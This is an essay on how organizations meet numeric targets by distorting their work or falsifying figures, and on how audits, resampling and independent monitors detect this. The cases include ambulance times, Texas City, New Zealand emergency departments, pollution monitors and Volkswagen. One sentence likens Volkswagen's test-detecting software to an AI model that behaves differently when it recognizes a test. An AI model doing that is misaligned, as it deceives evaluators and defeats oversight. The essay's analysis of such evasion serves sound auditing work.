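An ambulance service can meet the eight-minute target by moving depots from the countryside into towns, as some English services allegedly did. Suppose a service gets 100 life-threatening calls, 80 from a town and 20 from nearby villages. It reaches 56 of the town calls and 12 of the village calls in time, or 68% overall, which misses the 75% target. It then closes its village depot and bases those ambulances in the town. Now it reaches 72 town calls and 4 village calls in time, or 76% overall. The service meets the target and every recorded time is correct, but a villager's chance of getting an ambulance within eight minutes has dropped from 60% to 20%.

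Bevan and Hood add that a service that does this can't beat the target by much, because its rural callers will nearly always wait too long. In the example, even a perfect record in town would bring the total to only 84%. Real services did tend to reach 75% and improve little beyond that. This fits the allegations, but services may also have stopped trying to improve once they met the target. Bevan and Hood don't say how many depots moved or how many delays followed, so the case shows how a service could distort its work but is weaker evidence that many did.

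The evidence about surgeons is no firmer. Where hospitals publish death rates for operations, Bevan and Hood report anecdotes of surgeons who became reluctant to take on high-risk patients. They put the typical death rate at about 2%, so a surgeon who does 100 operations a year can expect two deaths, and one more would raise that year's rate to 3%. Turning away the sickest patients would lower the rate without anyone misreporting a death. But those patients stand to gain most from surgery, and if they die without an operation, their deaths don't count in the surgeon's figures.

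### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack, formed a cloud of vapor and caught fire. Managers had known before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and pressure valve were not working properly, but nobody had repaired them.

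The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Eight months before the explosion, BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting company executive that its recordable injury rate was the "best ever". That rate measures personal safety, the protection of individual workers from accidents such as falls. Process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks, was getting worse. Leaks and spills from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Texas City ranked 79th out of 82 American refineries for the share of time it was available to run, after allowing for maintenance.

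The refinery's incentives help explain the gap. The site kept a list of process safety problems from safety reviews and accident investigations, and until 2003 the share it had dealt with counted toward bonuses. BP then removed this share from the bonus formula. The share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager responsible for process safety said that it had fallen since the change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict something like this, because BP had stopped rewarding one task and kept rewarding others that competed with it.

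Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 heard a similar explanation. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. Individual injuries counted for or against a manager immediately, but the consequences of skipping maintenance might come years later, when someone else was in charge.

But apart from the change in the bonus formula, BP was also cutting costs. It ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the site won back less than half of it. A refinery short of money might have neglected its pipes under any set of indicators, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from indicator pressure. The budget cuts and the indicators probably made each other's effects worse, since a cut to maintenance would not show up in the injury rate.

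The injury rate also misled the people who read it. BP's vice president for safety in refining told the investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". That month the site's business plan had warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

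The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. As Izundu reported for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, it concluded that BP had made real progress on personal safety but had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel also warned that a long time without a major accident doesn't necessarily mean all is well. As the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out, the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion, so its findings are better evidence of how executives misread their figures than of why the tower overflowed.

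People can misread a number this way without any pressure. The injury rate would have been a bad guide to the risk of explosions even if nobody's bonus had depended on it, because falls are common and explosions are rare, and different precautions prevent each. The pressure made this worse by giving managers a reason to work on the injury rate while the pipes corroded.

The rate may also have been inaccurate. The same business plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", so Texas City may have had both harms at once. But even if every unreported sprain had been counted, the executives would have learned almost nothing from the corrected rate about a tower with a broken level transmitter.

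### The four-hour target and its missing side effects

These cases are memorable partly because they went badly wrong, and targets that work don't lead to inquiries. England's four-hour emergency target offers a fairer test, because Kelman and Friedman studied all 155 hospital trusts that had to meet it. They found that waiting times fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for the side effects critics had predicted and found no evidence of any.

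This is hard to reconcile with what doctors reported at the time. Bevan and Hood cite surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, in which members described hospitals bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. The recorded waits would then be accurate for that period but unrepresentative of the rest of the year, and the figure would not include the patients whose operations were cancelled. The surveys are decent evidence that this happened, but they are a weak guide to how common it was, because doctors who dislike a target may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

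In *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, Jones, Chalmers and colleagues (2012) think Kelman and Friedman's method could easily have missed such side effects. New Zealand's government had introduced its own target, of six hours for 95% of emergency patients. The researchers object that Kelman and Friedman's study covered only deaths and admissions to hospital wards, and that its results conflicted with other reports based on the same data. They also doubt that statistics alone could detect the side effects, because different hospitals will find different ways to meet a target, and these may be too varied to show up in national data.

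The last objection is easy to check with rough numbers. Suppose 10 of 155 equally large hospitals each let the same kind of care get 10% worse. The national average would then worsen by about 0.6%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. If each of the 10 neglected a different kind of care, no average would worsen by even 0.1%. And no analysis of national figures for deaths or admissions would reveal that 25 people had lost their sight in one city.

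The objection is a good reason not to read "no evidence of side effects" as "no side effects", but it isn't evidence that there were many. Harm too small or scattered to move a national average can't be very large nationally, at least for the outcomes the researchers checked. Kelman and Friedman's study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the target caused widespread deaths, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it made patients elsewhere in the hospital wait longer in pain. The conflict with other reports could be more damaging to the study, because it would mean that the finding depends on how one analyzes the data, but Jones and colleagues don't say what the conflict was.

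When a study finds no side effects, people who believe in them can say that the researchers looked in the wrong place. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by announcing in advance where they would look. They planned to compare the three years before the target with the three years after it. For all of New Zealand's health districts, they would examine how long patients stayed and how many came back within 48 hours, which might mean that a hospital had sent them home too early. At four hospitals, they would also check a random sample of patient records to see how long people had waited for pain relief, for antibiotics for a severe infection or for surgery on a broken hip, and they would study how staff had responded to the target. If effort had moved away from these patients, such records would be much more likely to show it than a national death rate.

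The four-hour target might also have done little damage because meeting it can improve care elsewhere in the hospital. An emergency department often can't move a patient on because the wards have no free bed. To meet the target, the hospital may have to run its wards better and send people home sooner once they have recovered, which also helps patients who never came through the emergency department. This is the version of the model in which the tasks help each other. Advocates of emergency targets make this argument, and Jones and colleagues note that computer simulations of hospitals support it, though a simulation can only show that the effect is possible. At the eye hospital, the tasks competed, because an appointment that went to a new patient was one that a follow-up patient could not have.

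### When effort is supposed to move

By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not have England's system of targets and star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. Some English hospitals had falsified their waiting lists, but probably too few to explain differences this large. Long waits had been a problem in the health service for decades, and the targets and ratings were meant to shift effort toward ending them.

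People who had to meet targets often agreed. Wright told parliament that the committee's witnesses from hospitals, schools and police forces had serious reservations about targets but kept saying that they provided a focus. The chief constable of Thames Valley police said that robbery in the area was high and rising, and that a target for reducing it had "completely energised the organisation". That may well be true, but the chief constable doesn't say in the quoted testimony what officers were doing less of while they concentrated on robbery, so it is hard to know whether the public benefited overall.

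One way to decide whether a shift was a harm is to ask whether the target's designers would have accepted it if they had known about it beforehand. By this test, the shift at the eye hospital was clearly a harm. The health ministry responded to the story by insisting that it had always told hospitals to put clinical priorities first, so by its own account it never wanted them to delay glaucoma patients for the sake of new patients.

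The ambulance example above is harder to judge. Closing the village depot meant that 16 more people in town got an ambulance within eight minutes and 8 fewer people in the villages did. That would please a minister who wanted to reach as many dying patients as possible, but not one who had promised everybody a fast ambulance. A target of 75% within eight minutes is consistent with either aim.

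## Which cases fall between the two?

Most of the cases so far can be sorted by the recount test, which is whether an honest recount of the same events under the same rules would give the same number. Misreported figures fail the test, whatever the motive, while figures that people reached by distorting their work pass it. For example, the English ambulance times that somebody changed to under eight minutes fail, but the waiting times at Bristol Eye Hospital pass, even though patients there lost their sight.

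Passing the test doesn't make the conduct acceptable. The test also requires people to agree on which events to recount and which rules to apply, and in the hard cases they can reasonably disagree about either.

### Ambulance queues and trolleys in hallways

Some English hospitals kept patients in ambulances queued outside until the emergency department was confident it could deal with them within four hours. Bevan and Hood warn that this may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, because a waiting ambulance can't answer calls, and they cite a case in which someone died.

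The same events can be either harm, depending on when the clock officially starts. Suppose an ambulance reaches the hospital at noon, and the patient goes inside at one o'clock and leaves at half past four. If the clock starts when the patient goes inside, a reported stay of three and a half hours is accurate, but the hospital has met the target by making the patient wait an hour in the parking lot, which is distorted behavior. If the clock starts when the ambulance arrives, the stay was four and a half hours, and a hospital that reports three and a half has misreported it.

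English hospitals also had to get emergency patients into a bed within 12 hours of admitting them. Some responded by putting trolleys (wheeled stretchers) in hallways and counting them as beds. An auditor with a written definition, such as a bed on a staffed ward, could exclude them. Without one, two honest auditors might reach different totals, so the recount test has no single answer. An auditor can then at best report the figure both ways, so that readers can see how much it changes when trolleys count as beds.

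### The six-hour target in New Zealand

Both harms appeared in the same emergency departments under New Zealand's six-hour target, which took effect in 2009. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) covers four hospitals that together handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits. It draws on records of patients' stays from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with clinicians and managers. Staff at all four hospitals described gaming, although the interviewer had not asked specifically about it.

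Some of them described clock-stopping, or recording that a patient has left the department while the patient is still there. At one hospital, charge nurses scanned patients out just before the six-hour mark, though the patients were still waiting to go up to a ward. One colleague thought this was unsafe. Clock-stopping is misreporting, because an observer timing departures at the door would have recorded a later time.

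Staff also moved patients to short-stay units, where they could observe them for some hours without admitting them to an ordinary ward. Time in these units did not count toward the target. Hospital 1, the smallest of the four, used an assessment unit in the same way. A surgical patient who arrived at 10 p.m. would stay in the emergency department until nearly 4 a.m. and then move to the unit, because no surgical registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) worked overnight. The hospital accurately recorded a stay of just under six hours, but the patient was still waiting for a surgeon.

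Hospital 1 had also set up four observation beds that the emergency team managed. Much like calling a trolley a bed, entering patients in the system as observation patients immediately exempted them from the target, even though they remained under the emergency team's care.

It is hard to tell false times from real transfers using records alone. The researchers took patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes and calculated the share recorded at exactly 360, which should be about 10% without interference. The share rose at all four hospitals once they had a six-hour target. Lines (2020) gives the range as 11% to 38% in *Games People Play*, a commentary on the study. Tenbensel and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of gaming. But 360 is the only one of these ten values that meets the target, so staff who really hurried patients out at the deadline would also raise the share, just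 as they could cause honest bunching at four hours in England.

The researchers also measured how far stays bunched just under the limit. Let a be the percentage of admitted patients whose stay ended in the last 15 minutes before six hours, and let b and c be the percentages in the 15 minutes before and after that. Then:

height of the spike = a − (b + c)/2

In 2009 only one hospital had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 three hospitals had spikes of around 4 points, and Hospital 1 had one of more than 8. The researchers acknowledge that this measure picks up transfers to short-stay units as well as false times. The interviews are therefore better evidence that staff were both transferring patients and recording false times.

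### Reported stay and total stay

An earlier paper from the same project measured how much the transfers mattered. Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand’s emergency department target*, calculated each patient's stay in two ways. The reported stay, which hospitals sent to the health ministry, left out time in a short-stay unit, while the total stay included it. The medians, in hours, were:

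| Year | Reported stay, all four hospitals | Total stay, all four hospitals | Reported stay, Hospital 4 | Total stay, Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 2009 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 2011 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 2012 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Both medians fell between 2009 and 2010, so patients' stays really did get shorter. The researchers credit changes such as a timetable that allowed three hours for assessment by emergency staff, two for assessment by the ward's doctors and one for the transfer. After 2010 the reported stay kept falling, but the total stay did not.

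The gap between reported and total stay was widest at Hospital 4, which opened a new emergency department and short-stay unit in 2011. A quarter of its patients had a reported stay of more than 9.8 hours in 2008 and more than 5.0 hours in 2012. For total stay, the threshold was 12.9 hours in both years. Clock-stopping can't explain much of this, because cutting twenty minutes from stays of about six hours hardly changes a median of three or four hours. Most of the gap comes from patients who really did go somewhere else.

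Many of those transfers were good for patients. A short-stay unit suits people who need watching for a few hours, and even a patient with no clinical reason to be there is better off than in a corridor. Emergency visits to the four hospitals also rose by 17% between 2009 and 2012, so keeping the total stay level was arguably an achievement. Staff said they sometimes moved patients only to avoid missing the target, but nobody counted how often, so we can't tell how many transfers were harmful. Still, the figures show that after 2010 a fall in the reported stay was no longer good evidence that patients were getting through the hospital faster.

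Hospital 4 also improved its percentage by adding easy cases, much as a surgeon can improve a death rate by turning away hard ones. When family doctors referred patients to the emergency department, the hospital sent those patients straight to the short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency patients. In 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues accept that the direct referrals were legitimate care but argue that these patients should not have counted, because emergency staff did not look after them. The hospital's percentage was false if the rules excluded such patients, and accurate but flattering if the rules left the matter open.

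Very short stays affected the percentage less than their 24% share might suggest. A 95% target allows five patients in every hundred to stay too long. Without the 24 who could hardly fail, it would allow only 3.8 of the other 76 to do so. Hospital 4 reported 97.8% for the last quarter of 2012. If very short stays made up the same share in that quarter, excluding them would have lowered the figure to about 97%, still above the target.

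Managers under pressure to meet the target made a strategic decision to count these patients. When an organization changes its counting rules in this way, a recount will match its figure only under the new rules. An auditor comparing two years has to apply the same rules to both.

### Motive, opportunity and means

Tenbensel and colleagues explain the gaming by opportunity and means. All four hospitals had the same opportunity, because their own staff recorded when patients arrived and left, the hospitals could alter the data before submitting it, and no independent auditor checked it. The means were places to put patients, which increased as new short-stay units opened.

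The motives varied. At Hospital 1, the chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff, who had few spare beds and resorted to using ward corridors and the assessment unit. At Hospital 4, senior managers made the short-stay unit part of a plan for the whole hospital. Hospital 3 put less pressure on its staff, and some of its clinicians resisted it. Hospital 3 gamed less than Hospitals 1 and 4, but it was the only one of the four that never met the target, reaching about 85%.

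The researchers had expected the worst performers to game the most, but gaming increased as hospitals got closer to the target. They conclude that the strategies of senior managers mattered more than the morals of frontline staff. The interviews support this, but the four hospitals differed in size, buildings and growth as well as in management, so comparing them can't isolate one cause.

The government stopped publishing results in 2017 but has since brought the target back. According to the New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026), hospitals dealt with 76.3% of emergency patients within six hours in April to June 2026, up from 73.9% a year earlier. If time in short-stay units still doesn't count, some of that gain may again come from transfers to those units.

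### Clean air every sixth day

For American air pollution monitors, it is unclear which events to recount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep particle pollution below national limits, but to save money it let many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days. It published the dates before each year began. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to examine pollution on the other five days.

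Particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days between 2001 and 2013. The gap was more than 7% when the county's average for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the county's air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap near sites that monitored every day, and when a site that monitored every sixth day shut down, the gap there disappeared. Neither the weather nor the working week repeats every six days, so the pattern is strong evidence that people were responding to the monitoring schedule.

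It is hard to say who reduced pollution on monitored days. Local governments were 10% more likely on those days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and use less energy. But Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can more easily shift production from one day to another.

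The gap is small, but it could determine whether a county complies. If the annual limit were 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter, a county whose air averaged 14.9 on monitored days and was 1.6% dirtier on the rest would have a true average of 15.1. It would break the limit but report that it had met it. This is a rough illustration, because the satellite measures a whole column of air at about 10:30 each morning, while a ground monitor typically samples air at one point for 24 hours.

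Rechecking the monitored days would give 14.9, so the figure passes the recount test. Someone could object that 14.9 is false because the limit applies to the whole year. Both descriptions are defensible. But every reading was correct, and the error came from treating monitored days as typical, so anyone who checked only the readings would miss it.

Missing readings are harder to classify. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to be off when local governments were forecasting bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, had a sampling rate 33% lower on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. Every recorded reading may be correct, and a recount can't recover readings that nobody took. Skipping a sample that the rules required resembles leaving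 an injury out of a log. If the rules allowed the operator to skip it, the record is accurate but unrepresentative.

### Volkswagen's laboratory results

In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over diesel cars whose laboratory results were accurate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company sold about 590,000 vehicles in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test from the pattern of speeds that regulators publish for it. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. Engineers later added a feature that used the angle of the steering wheel to make the test easier to detect.

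EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) revealed the discrepancy between road and laboratory emissions in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, after driving three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. Over five routes, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. In a state laboratory, the first averaged 0.022 grams per kilometer over two runs and the second 0.016 over three, roughly half the limit or less.

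Volkswagen's emissions figures pass the recount test because regulators would have got the same answer however often they repeated the laboratory test. The cars still broke the law, which bans any device that defeats a required part of the emission controls. Volkswagen also lied to regulators about the software and gave them misleading data to suggest an innocent technical fault, so the case combined accurate test results with false statements about what they meant. An AI model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can also produce accurate results that mislead.

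### A continuum from gaming to cheating

Tenbensel and colleagues note that many authors place gaming and cheating on a continuum, with creative classification an example of the first and falsification an example of the second. They count falsified data as a form of gaming. Their evidence partly supports this view, since the same pressure from managers led to both false times and unnecessary transfers. A nurse who signs a patient out as the porter arrives is doing something only slightly different from signing the patient out twenty minutes earlier. Anyone deciding whom to blame, or judging how much trust staff have lost in a target, may reasonably treat all of this as one problem.

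Treating the two harms as one problem is less helpful when choosing a defense. Tenbensel and colleagues argue that gaming was inevitable without independent checks, and that removing the opportunity is the most straightforward way to prevent it. Independent checks would probably have caught much of the clock-stopping. But an auditor who checked the record of the patient moved at 4 a.m. would have found that the time was correct. The ministry also needed the total stay to see that the patient was still waiting. Publishing the total stay would not have prevented the clock-stopping, because staff could still have recorded a false departure time.

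Volkswagen had cheated in a way that more laboratory tests would not have revealed, so its settlement with the government required the company to test its cars in use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

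## What catches and deters false figures?

The usual defense against false figures is an audit, in which someone checks the reported figures against evidence. The auditor is supposed to have no stake in the result, but often does. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors known to be strict could expect to lose customers.

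### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The old system's formal safeguards were already strict. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. Auditors who charged so little probably had not taken every reading they reported.

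The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the readings by making unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

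Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 84.5% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 55.7% of the rechecks were. By this measure, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. The pattern was clearest for particles in chimney smoke. Auditors put 73% of these readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while 19% of the rechecks fell there and 59% were over the limit. Many auditors seem to have picked a number that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

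Part of the gap may have arisen even though auditors reported accurate readings. The factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their pollution controls that day and switched them off afterwards. But this doesn't explain why so many readings landed just below the limit, or how auditors could charge less than it cost to take the readings.

The new system reduced false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of readings in the rechecks.

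About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one measure of water pollution, in plants whose waste got no further treatment, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter, so a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter. A plant at the average of 191 could have cut its pollution by that much and still been far over the limit of 30. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

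A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for some of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest figures reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them, and had little effect on plants it was unlikely to punish.

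### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got the same four-part package, so comparing the two groups shows only the effect of the whole package. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

Some of the parts probably wouldn't work alone. If a central fund pays auditors but factories still choose them, a factory can keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Rechecks give an auditor a reason to be accurate, but a reputation for leniency is still worth money if factories do the hiring. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take the higher pay and invent the numbers as before.

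There are some hints about what the individual parts did. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, although actual pollution there seems to have been falling. That suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so some other change at the start of the second year could explain the jump. The researchers also found tentative evidence that auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they thought someone might check those readings too.

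Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They measured results for only two years and warn that these could weaken if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### What 300 clean records prove

The Gujarat rechecks are an example of resampling, which means remeasuring a random selection of cases and comparing the results with the report. Resampling can expose false records, and a clean result puts a likely upper limit on how many there are.

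Suppose an ambulance service has 10,000 response times on file. An auditor draws 300 at random, compares each with the vehicle's tracking data and finds no errors. If a share p of all the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this comes to 4.9%. If 1% or more of the records were wrong, an auditor would get a sample this clean less than 5% of the time, so statisticians give 1% as the 95% upper bound on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a run of operations without a disaster. If n cases contain no bad events, the upper bound is about 3/n. A hundred clean records give a bound of 3%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. The same arithmetic works for a random sample of an AI system's logs.

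A bound of 1% may be too loose when the service has only just met a threshold target. Suppose it reports reaching 75.5% of calls in time, against a target of 75%. If someone changed 1% of all records from late to on time, the true figure is 74.5% and the service missed its target. To rule out an error rate above 0.5%, the auditor needs about 600 clean records.

Auditors can sometimes check fewer records by sampling those where a false figure would benefit whoever reported it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records are false, and all of them are among the 500 with times just under eight minutes. An auditor who draws 300 records from the whole file has about a 5% chance of missing every false one, compared with about 0.1% for an auditor who draws only 30 from those 500. However, a clean result from the smaller sample would apply only to those 500 records.

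These calculations assume that the auditor chooses records at random, that the service can't predict which ones, and that the auditor will recognize a false record. If the tracking data exposes only half of the false records, the bound from 300 clean records doubles to 2%.

Rechecks also deter people who can't tell which records someone will check. An auditor who invents readings for ten factories, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. Whether that keeps the auditor honest depends on what happens after a recheck. A single mismatch may prove little, because pollution changes from week to week, so the Gujarat bonus depended on an average over several pollutants.

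### Events that nobody recorded

Auditors can't find unrecorded events by rechecking records. If a track worker hides a sprained back from his supervisor, the injury log has no entry for an auditor to check. The auditor could confirm every injury in the log and still not know that the total was half what it should be.

To find missing events, an auditor needs a second source, like the compensation records that researchers matched with the American injury survey. Suppose an employer's log contains 60 injuries, a local clinic has records of 50, and 30 are on both lists:

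| | In the clinic's records | Not in the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| In the employer's log | 30 | 30 |
| Not in the employer's log | 20 | 20 (estimated) |

Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives 60 × 50 / 30, or 100 injuries in all. The two lists together contain 80, so 20 are on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, which compared official and church records of deaths, uses a formula that gives the number of missing cases directly. The formula multiplies the number found only on the first list by the number found only on the second, then divides by the number on both. Here, that is 30 × 20 / 30, or 20 again.

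*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two lists of injuries, one with 70,063 and the other with 44,075, and found 31,189 injuries on both. The simple formula would put about 16,000 injuries on neither list. The researchers estimated 13,522, using a model that adjusted for the workers' age, sex and country of birth.

As with the American records, such estimates are too low if fear keeps the same injuries off both lists. If 50 more workers in the example got hurt but told neither the employer nor the clinic, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 150.

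The estimate is also too low if fear makes reporting less likely without stopping it. Suppose 100 injuries each have a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and another 100, among frightened workers, have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 70 injuries, and about 37 would be on both. The formula would give a total of 132 instead of the true 200.

Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, discuss killings by the police. The killers have reason to hide these deaths, and the victims' families may be too frightened to report them. Lists of such deaths therefore tend to include well-known people and those who died in daylight, in a city, in front of witnesses. In *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, HRDAG, a group that applies statistics to human rights abuses, raises the same problem with an official American estimate. A death that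 journalists noticed was probably more likely to be in the official homicide reports too, which would make the estimate too low.

Lists can also overlap too much when nobody is hiding anything. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. If the police and the labor inspectorate know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard too and will record it as work-related. Conversely, if people who report an injury in one place are less likely to report it in another, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

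An auditor can't tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other in this way. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three lists, although only one of the studies it reviewed had done so. Even a third list won't help much if the same fear keeps people off it. An auditor would do better with a source that the pressure can't affect.

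### Automatic air pollution monitors in China

Another option is to take reporting away from the people who might falsify the readings. China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, which gave them a reason to make the air look cleaner than it was. It later automated air quality monitoring, on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the change. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

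Pollution readings jumped 35% when cities automated their monitoring, and the air itself is unlikely to have become that much dirtier on the same day. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low. Differences between the old and new instruments could explain some of the jump, but probably not all of it. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after automation, so the earlier figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

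Automation makes it harder to write down a false number, but people can still interfere with the air that reaches the sensor. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, describe officials spraying water near automated stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings fell suspiciously low.

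In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared hourly readings from government stations in five cities with readings from monitors run by the U.S. embassy, covering January 2015 to June 2017. They found signs that the government stations were underreporting pollution in four of the cities, especially when the air was bad. The embassy monitors were useful because city officials had no control over them.

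### Who appoints and pays the auditor

In 2016 China's central government transferred operation of the stations from the cities to six private companies. The arrangement resembled the Gujarat experiment in some ways. The central government selected the companies and paid all their operating costs. Each company worked in many cities across several provinces, which was supposed to make it harder for the company to get close to local officials. But a city could still buy from the company that ran its stations, for example extra monitoring equipment for an industrial zone.

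Fisman and colleagues looked at pairs of cities and companies that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018. They found that after the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other companies. The average chance before the reform was 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion, which suggests that the secretary's career prospects were a factor.

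After a city signed its first such contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates of the air around the same stations showed no significant change. Local officials also became less likely to penalize polluting companies within 15 kilometers of a station, relative to companies farther away. Officials had less need to crack down on nearby factories if the station's readings had already improved.

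This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because the cities chose when to sign the contracts. Satellite estimates are also much less precise than ground monitors and could miss a small improvement. But reported pollution showed no sign of falling before the contracts, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason why it fell so soon afterwards when the satellites showed no drop. The drop was far smaller than the 35% jump that followed automation. Side contracts probably undid some of the gain from better monitoring, but nothing here suggests that the cities went back to underreporting as much as they had before automation.

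The Chinese case shows that an auditor's independence depends not only on who pays for the audit but also on what other business the auditor and the audited can do with each other. The central government could have banned the companies from doing other business with the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that fewer companies would then have bid for the monitoring work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the rechecks were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they couldn't win the auditors' customers.

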